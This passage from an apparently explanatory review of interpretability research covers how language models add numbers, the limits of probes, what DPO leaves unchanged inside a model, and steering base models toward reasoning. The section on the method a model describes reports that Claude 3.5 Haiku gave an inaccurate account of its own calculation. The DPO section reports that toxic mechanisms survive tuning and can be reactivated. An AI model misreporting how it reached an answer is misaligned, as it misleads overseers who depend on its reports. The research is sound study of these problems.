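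Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more regular structure in three models of similar size. The models encode a number partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100, much as a clock hand encodes the hour. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For example, in 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 has 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324, because each unit takes up 36 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which represents a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees represents 95.

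The two accounts are compatible, because neurons that respond to ranges and remainders could help read or combine such circles. A rotation works the same way for any pair of numbers within its range, which makes it more like a procedure than a table of memorised sums, although neither mechanism is the carrying method taught at school. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia, which were trained only to predict text, so this kind of mechanism can form without preference tuning. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the rules accounted for most of Pythia's arithmetic from early in its training.

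Later work has mostly made researchers more careful about what they conclude from probes. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that probes could read the last digit of the answer in all three models it examined, but they could also read 89 per cent of the other quantities it tested. Many of these quantities depend on the same digits, so a probe for one can succeed by reading another. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that every detail the researchers varied, including an irrelevant number and a colour word, left a trace at the end of the question. On bare additions, a probe could read both numbers almost perfectly, so a probe that seems to find their sum may be adding them itself.

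Even an untrained network can pass a badly chosen probing test. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) wrote numbers in base 8, where the last digit alone determines the remainder on division by 2, 4 or 8. Probes recovered these remainders perfectly from a network with random weights. Interventions provide stronger evidence for the addition mechanisms, as changing the proposed parts of the network changed its answers.

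### The method a model describes

A model can give a false account of how it did a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

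Claude probably learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. People have written many explanations of carrying, and a model learns to give them by predicting such text. To add correctly, the network only has to produce the right number, by whatever internal steps work. Preference tuning could widen the gap between the explanation and those steps, because raters can reward a clear explanation but cannot check whether it describes what the network did.

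This case differs from a chain of thought because Claude explained the sum after answering. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, those steps can affect the result, though only a test like that of Yu and colleagues can show whether they do. A model's convincing explanation of carrying is weak evidence that it carries, but the written method can still be useful when a model follows it.

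### What DPO left in place

Few studies have compared the inside of a model before and after preference tuning alone. In the best-known one, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer harmless continuations of a prompt to toxic ones. They had first identified parts of its feed-forward blocks that made toxic words more probable.

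After DPO training, the model wrote much less toxic text, although the parts that produce toxic language had hardly changed. DPO had made small changes throughout the network that together shifted its activations away from the region where those parts become active. When Lee and colleagues made the parts easier to activate again, toxic language returned to about its original level, so the training had bypassed the mechanism without removing it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) later found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the improvement, and that most of it comes from small changes in many other neurons.

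A habit of answering 1 or 2 might survive tuning in the same way. Preference pairs about familiar words could lead the network to bypass the habit, and an unusual format could bring it back. Nobody has shown this for counting. The comparison is also imperfect, because making toxic words less likely only requires the model to avoid something it already does, while counting correctly requires it to produce a specific number that depends on the input.

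### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the benefit of training by steering the base model. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four had been trained by reinforcement learning, four by distillation from a stronger model, and one by both. The reinforcement learning used mathematical problems with checkable answers, so the results concern RLVR rather than preference tuning.

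The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write next. In the test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step was due and added the matching vector to the base model.

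Steering recovered about 76 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and 11 per cent when it was distilled. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model for five of the nine pairs.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
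| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 |

In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. In two of these models, picking the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation changes the reasoning itself.

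The high recovery is good evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning, but the trained model still intervenes throughout the solution, as in the experiments that swapped tokens between models. By marking where its predictions differ from the base model's, it may pass on some of its ability to detect mistakes, which the base model might lack.

The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good steering vectors for these models. The three 32-billion-parameter models in the table also share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering raised its GSM8K score to 95.5 per cent with vectors from the model trained by reinforcement learning, but only to 78.4 per cent with vectors from the distilled model. The base model could therefore already solve most of the problems that the second set of vectors left unsolved.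 Distillation may still have taught it a different way of reasoning, but it did not need one to solve those problems.
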